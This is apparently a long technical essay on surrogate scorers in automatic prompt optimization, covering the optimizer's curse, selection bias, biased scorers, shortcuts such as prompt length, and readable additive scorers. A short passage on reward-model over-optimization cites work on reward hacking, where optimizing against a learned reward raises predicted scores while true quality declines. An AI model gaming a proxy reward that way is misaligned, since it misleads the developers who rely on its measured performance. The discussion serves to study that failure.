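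Zhang, He and colleagues also let a Gaussian process search outside the prepared set of prompts, and they directly scored the prompts it proposed. The prompts were for solving 100 business optimization problems with Claude 4 Sonnet, and the budget was 1,000 calls. Searching freely from the start reached an accuracy of 35.8%, and staying inside the prepared set reached 37.4%. Spending 800 calls inside the set and the last 200 outside it reached 41.7%. Each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points, so the gap between the first two may be noise. The higher result suggests that a scorer with enough data can help find good prompts beyond that data, provided the prompts it proposes are scored directly.

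Training on deliberately varied prompts is another possible remedy. In *Knowing How to Edit* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues built a pool of 11,530 prompt examples for questions from reasoning, science and law benchmarks. They used five standard templates, hybrids that joined parts of two prompts, and prompts that a language model wrote in six styles, including Socratic questioning and expert discussion. They included poor prompts on purpose. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each question ten times with each of its prompts, and they counted a prompt as good for that question if more than half of the answers were correct.

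The scorer was a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that read the full text of the question and the prompt. It correctly classified 83.7% of the validation examples, which made up 20% of the data. Boosted decision trees on embeddings, the approach of Sun and colleagues, reached 69% on the same data. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept all examples of a question or template on the same side of the split, so the validation prompts may have closely resembled prompts in the training data. Part of the scorer's accuracy could also come from recognising hard questions. Of the four measures it also learned to predict, question difficulty, which does not depend on the prompt, had the largest weight.

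Chen and colleagues then used the scorer to guide prompt revision on two benchmarks they had left out of its training. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the revised prompts raised accuracy from 47% to 52% with the original Llama, from 46% to 51% with Llama 3.1, and from 51% to 57% with GPT-4o. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, they raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 81% to 86%. The scorer was trained only on results from the original Llama, so these gains suggest that it may transfer to other tasks and models.

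Chen and colleagues' results are weak evidence about the scorer's predictions because they measure the final prompts, not how often the scorer was right on the new tasks. The system also diagnosed faults in each prompt and rewrote it, which could help even if the scorer's predictions were poor. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, revision guided by random numbers produced most of the improvement. The test sets had about 100 questions each, so a gain of 5 points is about five more correct answers. Chen and colleagues also did not train the same scorer on a narrow pool for comparison, so their results are consistent with the idea that broad coverage makes a scorer more reliable but don't isolate its effect.

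### Good prompts with low predictions

Wrong predictions can also be too low. In the logistic example above, a prompt that contributes −3 gets a predicted chance of 0.18, far below the worst training prompt, and there is as little evidence for this prediction as for the 0.99 at the other end. A Gaussian process makes a less extreme mistake by predicting an average score for any unfamiliar prompt, which is too low when the prompt is good.

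Some very odd prompts work well. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, studied one that an optimizer had produced for Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. In some of the puzzles, a person's honesty can't be determined, and the correct answer for that person is "unknown". The prompt contained the false claim that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more accurate. Claude tended to answer "unknown" too often, and that answer was usually wrong.

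The false instruction arose when a language model acting as a critic wrongly claimed that a puzzle with an undetermined answer could be solved completely, and the optimizer turned that criticism into a rule. Melcer and colleagues tested each of the prompt's eight sections by running it alone and by removing it from the full prompt. The section with the false claim had a clear effect on accuracy. When the optimizer worked from the correct answers instead, it usually wrote softer and more truthful advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". Claude often followed that advice only partly and did worse.

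This experiment didn't use a surrogate scorer, so it can't show that one would have underrated the prompt. The optimizer could keep the prompt because it measured candidates directly on validation puzzles. A scorer trained only on prompts with accurate instructions would have had no example of a false instruction that helped. The decisive claim was also a small part of a long text, so it might have had little effect on the embedding.

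Clumsy language is another poor guide to a prompt's performance. Zhang, He and colleagues also searched for prompts that would help GPT-4o pick which of two answers people had preferred. Their method selected prompts with repeated words and broken sentences. When every method could use the same number of tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for), these prompts scored higher than the fluent ones from two optimizers that write prompts with a language model. The fluent prompts scored higher when each method could make 50 calls regardless of tokens, so the errors probably didn't help in themselves. But a scorer that had learned to associate good writing with good results might have rejected prompts that worked.

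An underestimate is harder to discover than an overestimate. If a search selects an overrated prompt, the developer will notice the poor results in a direct test or once the prompt is in use. A prompt rated too low to make the shortlist never runs. Suppose its true accuracy is 90%, the scorer predicts 80%, and the shortlist takes only prompts with predictions above 82%. The search may then select a prompt with 84% accuracy, and its records will contain no sign of the missing 6 points. The search also won't generate revisions of the rejected prompt. Retraining the scorer on the prompts that the search scored directly won't correct the error, because the rejected prompt is not among them.

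## How choosing the highest prediction favours overestimated prompts

When a search selects the prompt with the highest predicted score, that prediction is too high on average, even if the surrogate scorer's predictions for all the candidates are right on average. This is because a prompt can rank first by being good, by being overestimated, or both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

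Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are each worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who chooses it will on average be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

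Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on normal errors or equal options. Call the prompt with the highest prediction the winner, and the prompt with the highest true score the best. Then

prediction(winner) − true(winner) ≥ prediction(winner) − true(best) ≥ prediction(best) − true(best)

The first step holds because no prompt has a higher true score than the best one, and the second because no prompt has a higher prediction than the winner. If the predictions are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the winner's overstatement averages zero or more.

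### The size of the overstatement

Suppose the true scores of K candidates have standard deviation s, and the scorer adds to each an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e. The predictions then have standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²). The highest of the K predictions lies σκ above the average true score, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16).

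Only part of that lead is real. If the true scores are also normally distributed, a prompt predicted to be d points above average is really h²d points above average, where h² = s²/σ² is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from true differences. This gives

predicted lead = σκ

true lead = h²σκ

overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply this formula to prompts selected by direct scoring on a few items, where the errors come from the choice of items. The same calculation applies to a scorer's prediction errors if they are independent and equally large for every prompt.

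In an example with 16 candidate prompts, the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the scorer's errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 4 points. The predicted scores then have a standard deviation (σ) of 5 points, and the share of their variance that comes from true differences between prompts (h²) is 9/25, or 0.36. On average, the selected prompt has a predicted lead of 8.9 points over the average candidate but a true lead of only 3.2, so the scorer overstates its lead by 5.7 points.

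Using the scorer was still worthwhile in this example. A random choice would have gained nothing over the average, and a perfect scorer would have gained 5.3 points. The prompt with the highest prediction was also the best choice given the predictions, because correcting for the curse shrinks every candidate's lead by the same fraction and doesn't change their order. The harm is that the developer expects too much. If the average candidate scores 75%, the developer expects about 84% from the selected prompt and gets about 78%.

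Longer searches increase the overstatement. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, an average search of 35 expansions with four revisions each produced 140 candidates. With the same spreads as above and 140 independent candidates, the predicted lead would be 13.1 points and the true lead 4.7, an overstatement of 8.4.

Large differences between candidates reduce the overstatement, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They originally published a disappointment of 0.22 for three options whose true values are one standard error apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they traced this figure to a mistake in their simulation and raised it to 0.54. For options two standard errors apart, they corrected the figure from 0.05 to 0.21.

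Shared errors also reduce the overstatement caused by selection. If a scorer overrates every prompt by 5 points, the ranking does not change, but the winner's predicted score is still 5 points too high. Prompts with similar wording probably have similar errors, so 140 close variants of one instruction would produce a smaller overstatement than the one calculated above. An unusual prompt shares less of its error with the others.

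### Five unusual prompts among a hundred

Scorers tend to make larger errors on prompts unlike their training data, for the reasons given in the previous section. Suppose a search produces 95 ordinary prompts and 5 unusual ones. The scorer is unbiased for both groups, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points on the ordinary prompts and 10 points on the unusual ones.

For an unusual prompt, 10 points is one standard deviation, so each has a 15.9% chance of being overestimated by more than that. The chance that this happens to at least one of the five is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58%. For an ordinary prompt, 10 points is five standard deviations, and the chance that any of the 95 is overestimated by more than that is about 3 in 100,000.

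The effect on selection also depends on the true scores. Suppose the true scores in both groups have the same average and a standard deviation of 3. The table shows the average results when 5% of a search's candidates are unusual and the search picks the candidate with the highest prediction.

| Candidates | Chance that an unusual prompt is selected | Predicted lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
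| 20 | 27% | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 66% | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 23.5 | 2.0 |

With 100 candidates, the search selects one of the five unusual prompts about two thirds of the time. If it had chosen among only the 95 ordinary ones, the selected prompt's true lead would have averaged 6.2 points, twice the average with all 100. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 makes the selected prompt worse, although its predicted score is 10 points higher.

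In this example, h² is 9/13 for ordinary prompts, so one with a predicted lead of 9 points has an expected true lead of 6.2. For unusual prompts h² is 9/109, so one with a predicted lead of 15 points has an expected true lead of only 1.2. The search still selects the unusual prompt because it compares only the predictions.

The figures depend on the assumed spreads, and no published study has measured how much a scorer's errors differ between ordinary and unusual prompts. If unusual prompts also varied more in true quality, more of their predicted lead would be real. The example also assumes that errors are negative as often as they are positive. A scorer that systematically overrates certain unusual prompts, such as very long ones, would select them even more often.

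### Revising an overrated prompt

The calculations so far assume that all the candidates exist before the scorer rates them. In an iterative search like the one by Lee and colleagues, the predictions also determine which prompts the search revises, so it is likely to produce more revisions of an overrated prompt. These revisions share most of the prompt's text, so the scorer will probably overrate them too.

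Suppose prompt A has a true accuracy of 70% and a prediction of 80%, while prompt B has a true accuracy of 74% and a prediction of 76%. The search starts from A, writes four revisions, and continues from the one with the highest prediction. Assume each revision starts with A's true accuracy and prediction error, then adds a random change to each, with a standard deviation of 1 point for the accuracy and 2 points for the error. By the formula above, each round raises the prediction by 2.3 points and the true accuracy by about 0.5 points on average.

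After five rounds, the prediction is 91.5% and the true accuracy is 72.3%. The overestimate has grown from 10 points to 19, while the search's records show steady progress. The final prompt is still worse than B, which the search never revised. If the search had started from B, five rounds under the same assumptions would have raised B's true accuracy to 76.3%.

In practice, the predictions can't climb indefinitely, because they can't exceed 100% and a scorer's errors may shrink as the search continues. True accuracy may also be worse than in the example. Hu and Tang found that, in searches that used direct scoring, most rewrites after the first lowered accuracy.

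Running a trained scorer again does not reveal that it overestimated a prompt. The scorer gives the same prediction for the same prompt and items, and the part of the prediction that depends only on the prompt's text stays the same when the items change. With direct scoring, a prompt that did well on one set of items by luck will probably do worse on another.

### A surrogate for laser manufacturing

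*Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a surrogate's accuracy before and after an optimizer used it. The paper studies a manufacturing process in which a laser builds a metal part track by track. The order of the tracks affects how much the part warps, but finding out how much requires a physical simulation for each order.

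Wu and colleagues simulated 552 orders for parts with 12, 16, 24 or 40 tracks and combined warping, permanent deformation and surface stress into one score. They trained boosted decision trees to predict that score from features of the order. On validation cases from the same collection, the predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the simulated scores. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.

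They then trained a second model to generate orders that the surrogate would rate highly, without running the simulation. They simulated the eight highest-rated orders it generated for each number of tracks, 32 in total. For these orders, the Spearman correlation between prediction and simulation was only 0.28.

The drop in correlation probably exaggerates how much the surrogate's accuracy fell. Wu and colleagues chose the 32 orders for their high predictions, and correlation falls when predictions lie close together, even if the errors stay the same size. For example, if predictions and results have a correlation of 0.88 in a large, normally distributed population, the correlation within the 5% with the highest predictions is about 0.57. The measured 0.28 is also imprecise because it comes from only 32 orders, and its 95% interval is roughly −0.1 to 0.6.

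The results for each number of tracks are another reason not to rely on validation. The surrogate had its highest validation correlation, 0.95, on parts with 40 tracks, but the generated orders did worst there. The best of the eight would have ranked 147th among the 206 orders already simulated. For parts with 16 tracks, where the correlation was lowest, at 0.79, the best generated order would have ranked second of 78.

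These ranks don't show that the surrogate overrated all the poor orders, because the second model may have failed to find orders with high predictions. Wu and colleagues describe only three of the 32 as having predictions in the range they considered elite. The simulation confirmed two of them and showed that the surrogate had overestimated the third. The study still resembles a prompt search more closely than an ordinary validation test does, because an optimizer produced the candidates by searching for high predictions.

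### Over-optimization of reward models

A similar problem occurs when training language models. A reward model learns from human comparisons between pairs of answers and predicts how much people will like a new answer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this training continues. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports their finding that the predicted reward keeps rising throughout, while true quality at first rises with the square root of a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point, then peaks and declines.

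The closest equivalent to prompt selection is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work showing that results inevitably improve at first and then decline for a broad class of such methods. The survey also describes a similar decline with methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

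Unequal errors can produce such a decline, but equally large errors can't, since the true lead h²σκ then only grows with the number of candidates. In the table above, the true lead falls from 3.7 points with 20 candidates to 2.0 with 1,000, because a larger pool makes it more likely that the highest prediction belongs to a prompt with a very large error. With a single candidate there is no choice and the true lead is zero, so here too the lead rises before it declines.

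*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the peak must also depend on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from, and raises the question of how far developers should optimise with a given amount of data. In prompt selection, the corresponding quantity would be the number of training prompts. Lee and colleagues used one training set of 30 prompts and tested only the final prompt of each search, so their results can't show whether a shorter search would have found a better one.

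### When accurate predictions still promise false gains

The original optimizer's curse comes from random errors, and standard precautions can remove it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines a form that persists despite these precautions, in decisions such as which discount to offer a customer or which city to send a refugee to. Researchers often fit a model to past outcomes, use it to find better decisions, and then use the same model or another one to estimate the improvement. Of 55 such papers from ten years of *Management Science*, 53 estimated the improvement this way, and 35 used the same model for both steps.

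Some of these papers defended the practice by arguing that their model was accurate, stable and calibrated, or flexible enough to represent the true relationship. Others cited random assignment in the data, or sample splitting, which means training one model to make the decisions and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples in which these defences fail.

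In the first example, the model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the true relationship. The true outcome depends on a single adjustable quantity t between 0 and 1. It rises in a straight line from zero at t = 0 to a maximum at t₀, then falls in a straight line to zero at t = 1. The researcher fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over all values of t. If t₀ is close to 1, the line fits almost everywhere. But it keeps rising after t₀, so the highest prediction is at t = 1, where the true outcome is zero.

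Suppose t is the amount of legal detail in a prompt and the outcome is the gain in accuracy, which reaches its maximum of 20 points at t₀ = 0.99. The line's root-mean-square error over all prompts is then about 1.2 points, but for the prompt with the highest prediction, the predicted gain is 19.9 points and the true gain is zero.

The usual precautions don't help here. The line's accuracy is already high, because only 1% of the data lie in the region where it is badly wrong, and Bastani and colleagues argue that a model this accurate is also well calibrated. Random assignment already holds, since the values of t are evenly spread. Sample splitting has no effect, because two halves of an unlimited dataset produce the same line and therefore the same false prediction. More data would not help either. In this respect the example differs from a scorer trained without any long prompts, because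 the training data here already include the region where the predictions fail.

A more flexible model can avoid misspecification, but with limited data it needs regularisation, a penalty that keeps its weights small. The second example shows that this penalty can also create false gains. Refugees go to location A or B, and their outcome is b times some personal characteristic x in either location. Nearly all past refugees went to B. The model has one weight for x and another for x in location B, and the two effects are hard to separate using the data because the two features are almost always equal. The penalty therefore splits the effect evenly, giving each feature a weight of b/2.

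Refugees in B make up nearly all the test data, and the model predicts their outcomes correctly because the two halves add up to b. For refugees in A it predicts only half the effect. If b is 10, a person with x = −1 has a true outcome of −10 in either place, but the model predicts −10 in B and −5 in A. Choosing the higher prediction places this person in A for a predicted gain of 5, when the true gain is 0. Averaged over everyone, the false gain is about 0.2b. A model trained on separate data will split the effect in the same way, so sample splitting again doesn't protect against the error.

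The same thing could happen with prompts. Suppose a definition and a worked example nearly always appear together in the training prompts, and the definition adds 10 points of accuracy while the example adds nothing. A regularised scorer that counts definitions and examples would credit each with about 5 points. For a prompt with a definition and three examples, it would predict a gain of about 20 points, twice the true gain.

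### The refugee simulation

Bastani and colleagues also tested the problem on a realistic scale. They simulated 43 locations of limited capacity and refugees with the characteristics recorded in a real resettlement programme. A refugee's chance of finding work depended equally on the person and the location, with no interaction between the two. Every location was always full, so moving people around could change who found work but not how many, and the true gain from any matching was zero.

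Bastani and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 others. All three predicted gains in employment that didn't exist. With boosted decision trees, the method used in a well-known 2018 study of refugee matching, the predicted gain was around 60%, which would raise a starting employment rate of 34% to about 54%. The false gains were smaller for the other two models, a penalised logistic regression and a random forest, but this order could change with the settings of the simulation.

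They then checked the assignments with models trained on random resamples of the training data. The logistic regression's false gain remained, and the boosted trees' shrank but was still large. The random forest's mostly disappeared in this version of the simulation, but not in others. Agreement between retrained models therefore did not guarantee that the gain was real.

An alternative estimate uses only the refugees whose actual location happened to match the recommended one, and gives more weight to those whose match was less likely. It requires no predictions and was correct on average. But with 43 locations, few refugees matched, and the results varied too much to be useful.

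Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who ran the 2018 study, replied with real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). They re-examined their original assignments, for which the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. The estimate from matching refugees alone was 14.2 points, and two methods that use actual outcomes to correct the predictions gave 9.6 and 10.8. They concluded that the winner's curse had not produced the original result.

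The evidence from Bansak and colleagues makes a false gain of the simulated kind less likely, but it is imprecise. The 95% interval for the estimate of 14.2 points ran from −0.4 to 28.8, which is consistent with no real gain or with one twice as large as predicted. They suggest that regularisation may have helped by pulling high predictions towards the average, so that the model underrated the best matches. Their reply suggests that accurate models need not predict large false gains in practice, although the simulation shows that they can.

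### How far refugee matching resembles prompt selection

A system that picks a prompt for each question separately, as Sun and colleagues did, makes the same kind of decision as a resettlement agency that picks a location for each refugee. The system has thousands of chances to choose a pairing that the model overestimates, and these errors add up.

A search for one prompt to use on all items involves a single choice, so overestimates can't accumulate from separate choices for each item. Bastani and colleagues note that the standard corrections for the optimizer's curse work when everyone receives the same treatment and the number of options is finite, because the average observed outcome of each option is an unbiased estimate. This covers direct scoring of a fixed list of prompts, but not a surrogate scorer's predictions for prompts that nobody has run.

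The misspecification example therefore applies most directly to prompt selection, because it involves no individuals, only a single choice along a range of options. The false gain of 60% does not apply, because it came from 1,000 separate assignments. Bastani and colleagues consider the danger greatest with a moderate amount of data, enough to make a model look accurate but too little to check the rare choices that optimisation favours. The legal scorers fit this description, since they have many training records but few prompts.

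A prompt developer with labelled items can run the selected prompt on them before using it, which takes 200 calls for a score set of the usual size in the legal experiment. A resettlement agency, by contrast, has to wait months to learn whether an assignment worked, and can't send the same refugee to two cities and compare the results.

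## Systematic errors that high accuracy conceals

When a surrogate scorer rates a prompt on many items, its random errors largely cancel, because overestimates on some items offset underestimates on others. A bias that pushes every prediction for that prompt in the same direction does not cancel. If b is the bias, v is the standard deviation of the independent errors on single items, and n is the number of items, the typical error in the prompt's predicted score is

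√( b² + v²/n )

If a scorer overrates a prompt by 8 points on every item and v is 40 points, the typical error is 8.5 points on 200 items and 8.0 points on 8,279, the size of the larger score set in the legal experiment. The random part falls from 2.8 points to 0.4, so the score is much steadier but almost as wrong. Lee and colleagues plausibly credit the larger set with more stable average scores, but that stability is not evidence that the scores were right.

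In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how a shared error affects confidence intervals. Three language models judged 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, each using five wordings of the judging instruction. Messing took the average over all 15 combinations of model and wording as the target and computed 95% intervals from single combinations. The intervals were reasonably reliable with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because more data narrowed each interval around the result for one model and wording, which differed slightly from the target.

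In that study, averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers on a five-point scale. Averaging helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to disagree with people on the same comparisons. Surrogate scorers trained on the same 30 prompts could also share errors.

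A bias changes the ranking only if it differs between prompts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found such a difference when language models judged other models' answers. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), language models ranked every search system built on a language model above a group of better systems. These judges read real answers, while a surrogate scorer has only the prompt's text, so these results do not show how large a surrogate scorer's bias is.

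### Accuracy that comes from the items

Lee and colleagues validated their scorers by pair-level accuracy, how often a scorer correctly predicts whether the language model will answer a given item correctly under a given prompt. A scorer can do well on this measure while ignoring the prompt.

Suppose the language model answers 80% of items correctly under every prompt and 6% wrongly under every prompt. On the other 14%, the result depends on the prompt, and half of those results are correct. A prompt-blind baseline, which predicts from the item alone whether the model's answer is correct, is right on the 80%, the 6% and half of the 14%, for an accuracy of 93%. But it gives every prompt the same score, so it can't rank them.

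If half the prompts in this example succeed on 12 of the 14 prompt-dependent items in every 100 and the other half succeed on only 2, their accuracies are 92% and 82%. A scorer that correctly identified each prompt's group would reliably pick a good prompt and reach a pair-level accuracy of 98%. A scorer that can pick prompts no better than chance would be only 5 points lower.

This example is hypothetical, and the legal study did not include a prompt-blind baseline. Lee and colleagues also report a macro F1 of 0.93 for the logistic scorer's validation predictions, while the baseline above could reach only about 0.87. But if the language model were always right on 55% of items and always wrong on 31%, a prompt-blind baseline would reach about 0.93 on both accuracy and macro F1.

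How much of the variance in scores comes from the items depends on which prompts are compared. Messing tried four wordings on MMLU, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated average score, and the wording for 2.7%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they gave an answer. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would raise the wording's share to 70%. A scorer validated on the first four wordings could look accurate without having learned anything that would help it score the fifth.

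Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found a larger role for wording. They altered benchmark questions with typos, extra punctuation and paraphrases, and measured how often a model's answer to the same question switched between right and wrong. These switches made up about half of the variance in correctness for most open models and over a quarter for commercial ones. The equivalent share in the constructed example is 31%, so it is not extreme. Because they ran each version once, their figures also include any random variation in the models' answers.

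*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested for the same problem in models that predict the results of clinical trials from their descriptions. A model trained on a trial registry had 21% to 29% less error than always predicting the average effect. Adding a description of the outcome to basic facts about the trial's design improved the model's score by 0.13. Adding a description of the treatment did not help, changing the score by −0.01 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.06).

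*Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting which cancer cells respond to a drug absent from the training data. No description of the drug improved the correlation for ranking cells by more than 0.001 over a model with no drug information. Both studies show that a model can get a respectable score without using the input that a decision depends on, though neither concerns prompts.

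### When a cut-off reverses the ranking

The search in the legal experiment converted each predicted probability to right or wrong, with a cut-off at 50%. This can reverse the ranking of two prompts even if every probability is accurate.

Suppose prompt A has a 55% chance of a correct answer on every item, while prompt B has a 95% chance on 90% of the items and a 40% chance on the rest. With the cut-off, A scores 100% and B scores 90%, so the developer would choose A, even though its expected accuracy is 55% and B's is 89.5%. A larger score set doesn't help, because the cut-off rounds A's probability up on every item. Averaging the probabilities, as PromptEval does, would put B first.

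The problem would barely lower validation accuracy. If 29 of the 30 prompts in the validation data were like B, pair-level accuracy on those 29 would be 91.5%. Including the thirtieth, a prompt like A, would lower overall accuracy to 90.3%.

Of the two scorers in the legal experiment, only the neural network could produce such a reversal. The logistic scorer gives the stronger prompt a higher probability on every clause, so the cut-off can create ties but can't put the weaker prompt ahead.

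### Class balance and labels

Lee and colleagues trained the scorers on equal numbers of fair and unfair clauses, then used them to score prompts on a set in which 89% of clauses were fair. Balanced training data give a scorer more examples of the rare class. The change in proportions does no harm if the scorer can learn how each prompt performs on each class, but it can cause a wrong ranking if the scorer, like the logistic one, represents each prompt's strength with a single number.

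The table compares two imaginary prompts, a strict one that flags many clauses as unfair and a lenient one that flags few.

| | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses labelled correctly | 90% | 50% |
| Fair clauses labelled correctly | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy on balanced clauses | 80% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy with 89% fair clauses | 72% | 90% |
| Macro F1 with 89% fair clauses | 0.62 | 0.73 |

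If both were training prompts, logistic regression would tend to rate the strict prompt as stronger, because that prompt has more correct answers in the balanced data. The regression would then predict that the strict prompt also does better on fair clauses. The developer would see the strict prompt ranked first, although the lenient one is better on real contracts by both measures.

The scorer's validation accuracy might not show this, because Lee and colleagues measured it on the natural mix of clauses, so it depends mostly on the fair ones. A scorer that is correct on 96% of results for fair clauses and 70% for unfair ones has an overall accuracy of 93% on this mix.

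This bias alone can't explain why the logistic search ended with a prompt that missed most unfair clauses. But the class mix complicates the comparison with direct scoring. In the ordinary searches, about 45% of the 200 clauses in the score set were unfair, so the direct and surrogate searches differed in class mix as well as scoring method.

The scorers also received each clause's correct label as an input. The label doesn't reveal the answer, because the scorer predicts whether Llama is right, not whether the clause is fair. But it can let a scorer predict accurately without using the prompt. Suppose that under every prompt Llama correctly labels 95% of fair clauses and 30% of unfair ones. A rule that predicts success on every fair clause and failure on every unfair one is then 92% accurate, though it uses neither the prompt nor the text of the clause.

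In the search, this rule would give every prompt a macro F1 of 0.47, the score of a model that classifies everything as fair. A developer would notice identical scores. But if the scorer relied only partly on the label, the scores would differ, though less than they should, and nothing would look wrong. Because it needs the label, the scorer also can't rate prompts for questions without a known answer, unlike the scorer by Sun and colleagues.

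### Length as a shortcut

Prompts in the legal search tended to grow longer with depth. If they also improved with depth, length and quality would be correlated in the training data, and a scorer could predict well by using length as a proxy for quality. The developer would see predictions that matched the real scores of prompts from different depths, but the scorer would be little use for choosing among four revisions of one prompt, because their lengths are similar.

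Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, found a shortcut of this kind in commercial routers, services that try to send each question to the cheapest language model that can answer it. They tested six routers on questions from 17 benchmarks. Most sent nearly all the questions from a given benchmark to the same model, regardless of difficulty.

On one setting, Microsoft Azure's router tended to send harder questions to stronger models, with a rank correlation of 0.18 across all questions. Within single benchmarks, the average correlation was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. The router may therefore have been responding to a question's source instead of its difficulty. None of the six routers was more accurate than a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost. Wang and colleagues, who work at the company Fastino Labs, designed their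 own router, which did not beat the random choice either.

Some language models that judge answers have a related bias toward long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for long answers among cheap models but none among the most capable ones. It also shows that comparisons alone can't separate the effect of length and formatting on a judge's choices from the effect of quality. A prompt scorer trained only on data in which longer prompts are always better would have the same problem. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the preference for length varies by model family, so a correction that works for one provider's models may fail for another's.

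### Errors that cancel between groups

A scorer can predict a prompt's overall accuracy correctly and still be wrong about every group of items. Suppose it predicts that a prompt will label 92% of fair clauses and 74% of unfair ones correctly, when the true figures are 96% and 42%. If 89% of the clauses are fair, the predicted and true accuracies are both 90%. But the predicted macro F1 is 0.78 and the true one is 0.71, and the prompt misses more than half of the unfair clauses instead of the predicted rate of about a quarter.

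A developer who checked only overall accuracy would find perfect agreement. Errors can also cancel within a class. CLAUDETTE divides unfair clauses into nine categories, and a scorer could overrate a prompt on arbitration clauses and underrate it on content-removal clauses. The total would be right until someone used the prompt on contracts with a different mix of categories.

Learned predictors of correctness seem to miss differences between items. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) examined 12 routers and found that they favoured models that were strong overall instead of learning which model suits which question. Hard questions were a minority of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and a perfect choice of model. Missing these differences does less harm when a search needs one prompt for all items, because the search then compares prompts by overall strength.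 The estimate of overall strength must still be right for the items on which the developer will use the prompt.

### A change of language model

A surrogate scorer learns to predict one language model's mistakes. If the developer switches to another model, or the provider updates the existing one, the scorer's predictions stay the same, and its recorded validation accuracy still describes the previous model.

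Romanou and colleagues show that sensitivity to wording differs between models. They recorded the largest drop in accuracy from each type of alteration, averaged over six benchmarks. Adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by up to 21.6 points and GPT-5's by only 0.8. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's accuracy by up to 5.7 points and did not lower Llama's. A scorer trained on Llama's results would therefore penalise such formatting changes heavily and ignore paraphrasing, and both would be errors for GPT-5.

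Item difficulty can change too. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), a study of questions from a reading and writing test, points out that difficulty depends on the test taker's ability as well as the text. A clause that Llama gets wrong under every prompt may be easy for a stronger model, so even what a scorer has learned about the items may be out of date.

### What a black box adds

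All these errors are harder to notice when the scorer gives no reasons. If it predicts a macro F1 of 0.81 for a prompt, a reviewer can only accept the number or run the prompt to check it. If the output also showed that the scorer had added 6 points because the prompt was long, a lawyer could object that a long list of conditions might confuse the classifier.

Both scorers in the legal experiment are black boxes in this sense, even though the neural network has about 559,000 parameters and the logistic scorer only about 1,500. Apart from the weights for the label, each of the logistic scorer's weights applies to one number in an embedding, and that number has no meaning on its own. Nobody can tell from the weights whether the scorer rewards length, legal vocabulary or something else.

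### Scorers with readable parts

A scorer is easier to scrutinise if its inputs are features people can recognise, such as the counts of line breaks and colons in one version of PromptEval. Such scorers are usually additive, meaning each feature raises or lowers the prediction by a fixed amount regardless of the others.

Saeed, Saba and Candelieri (2026), in *Cost-Aware Preference-Based Bayesian Optimization for Structured Prompt Configuration of Large Language Models*, developed a method called MNL-PCO that works this way. It chooses among 23,328 configurations built from nine components, including four instruction templates, four output formats, a cue to reason step by step, and a limit on the length of the answer. Each option has a utility, and a configuration's total utility is the sum of its parts. The scorer learns the utilities by comparing configurations whose scores are known:

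P(a scores higher than b) = sigmoid( utility(a) − utility(b) )

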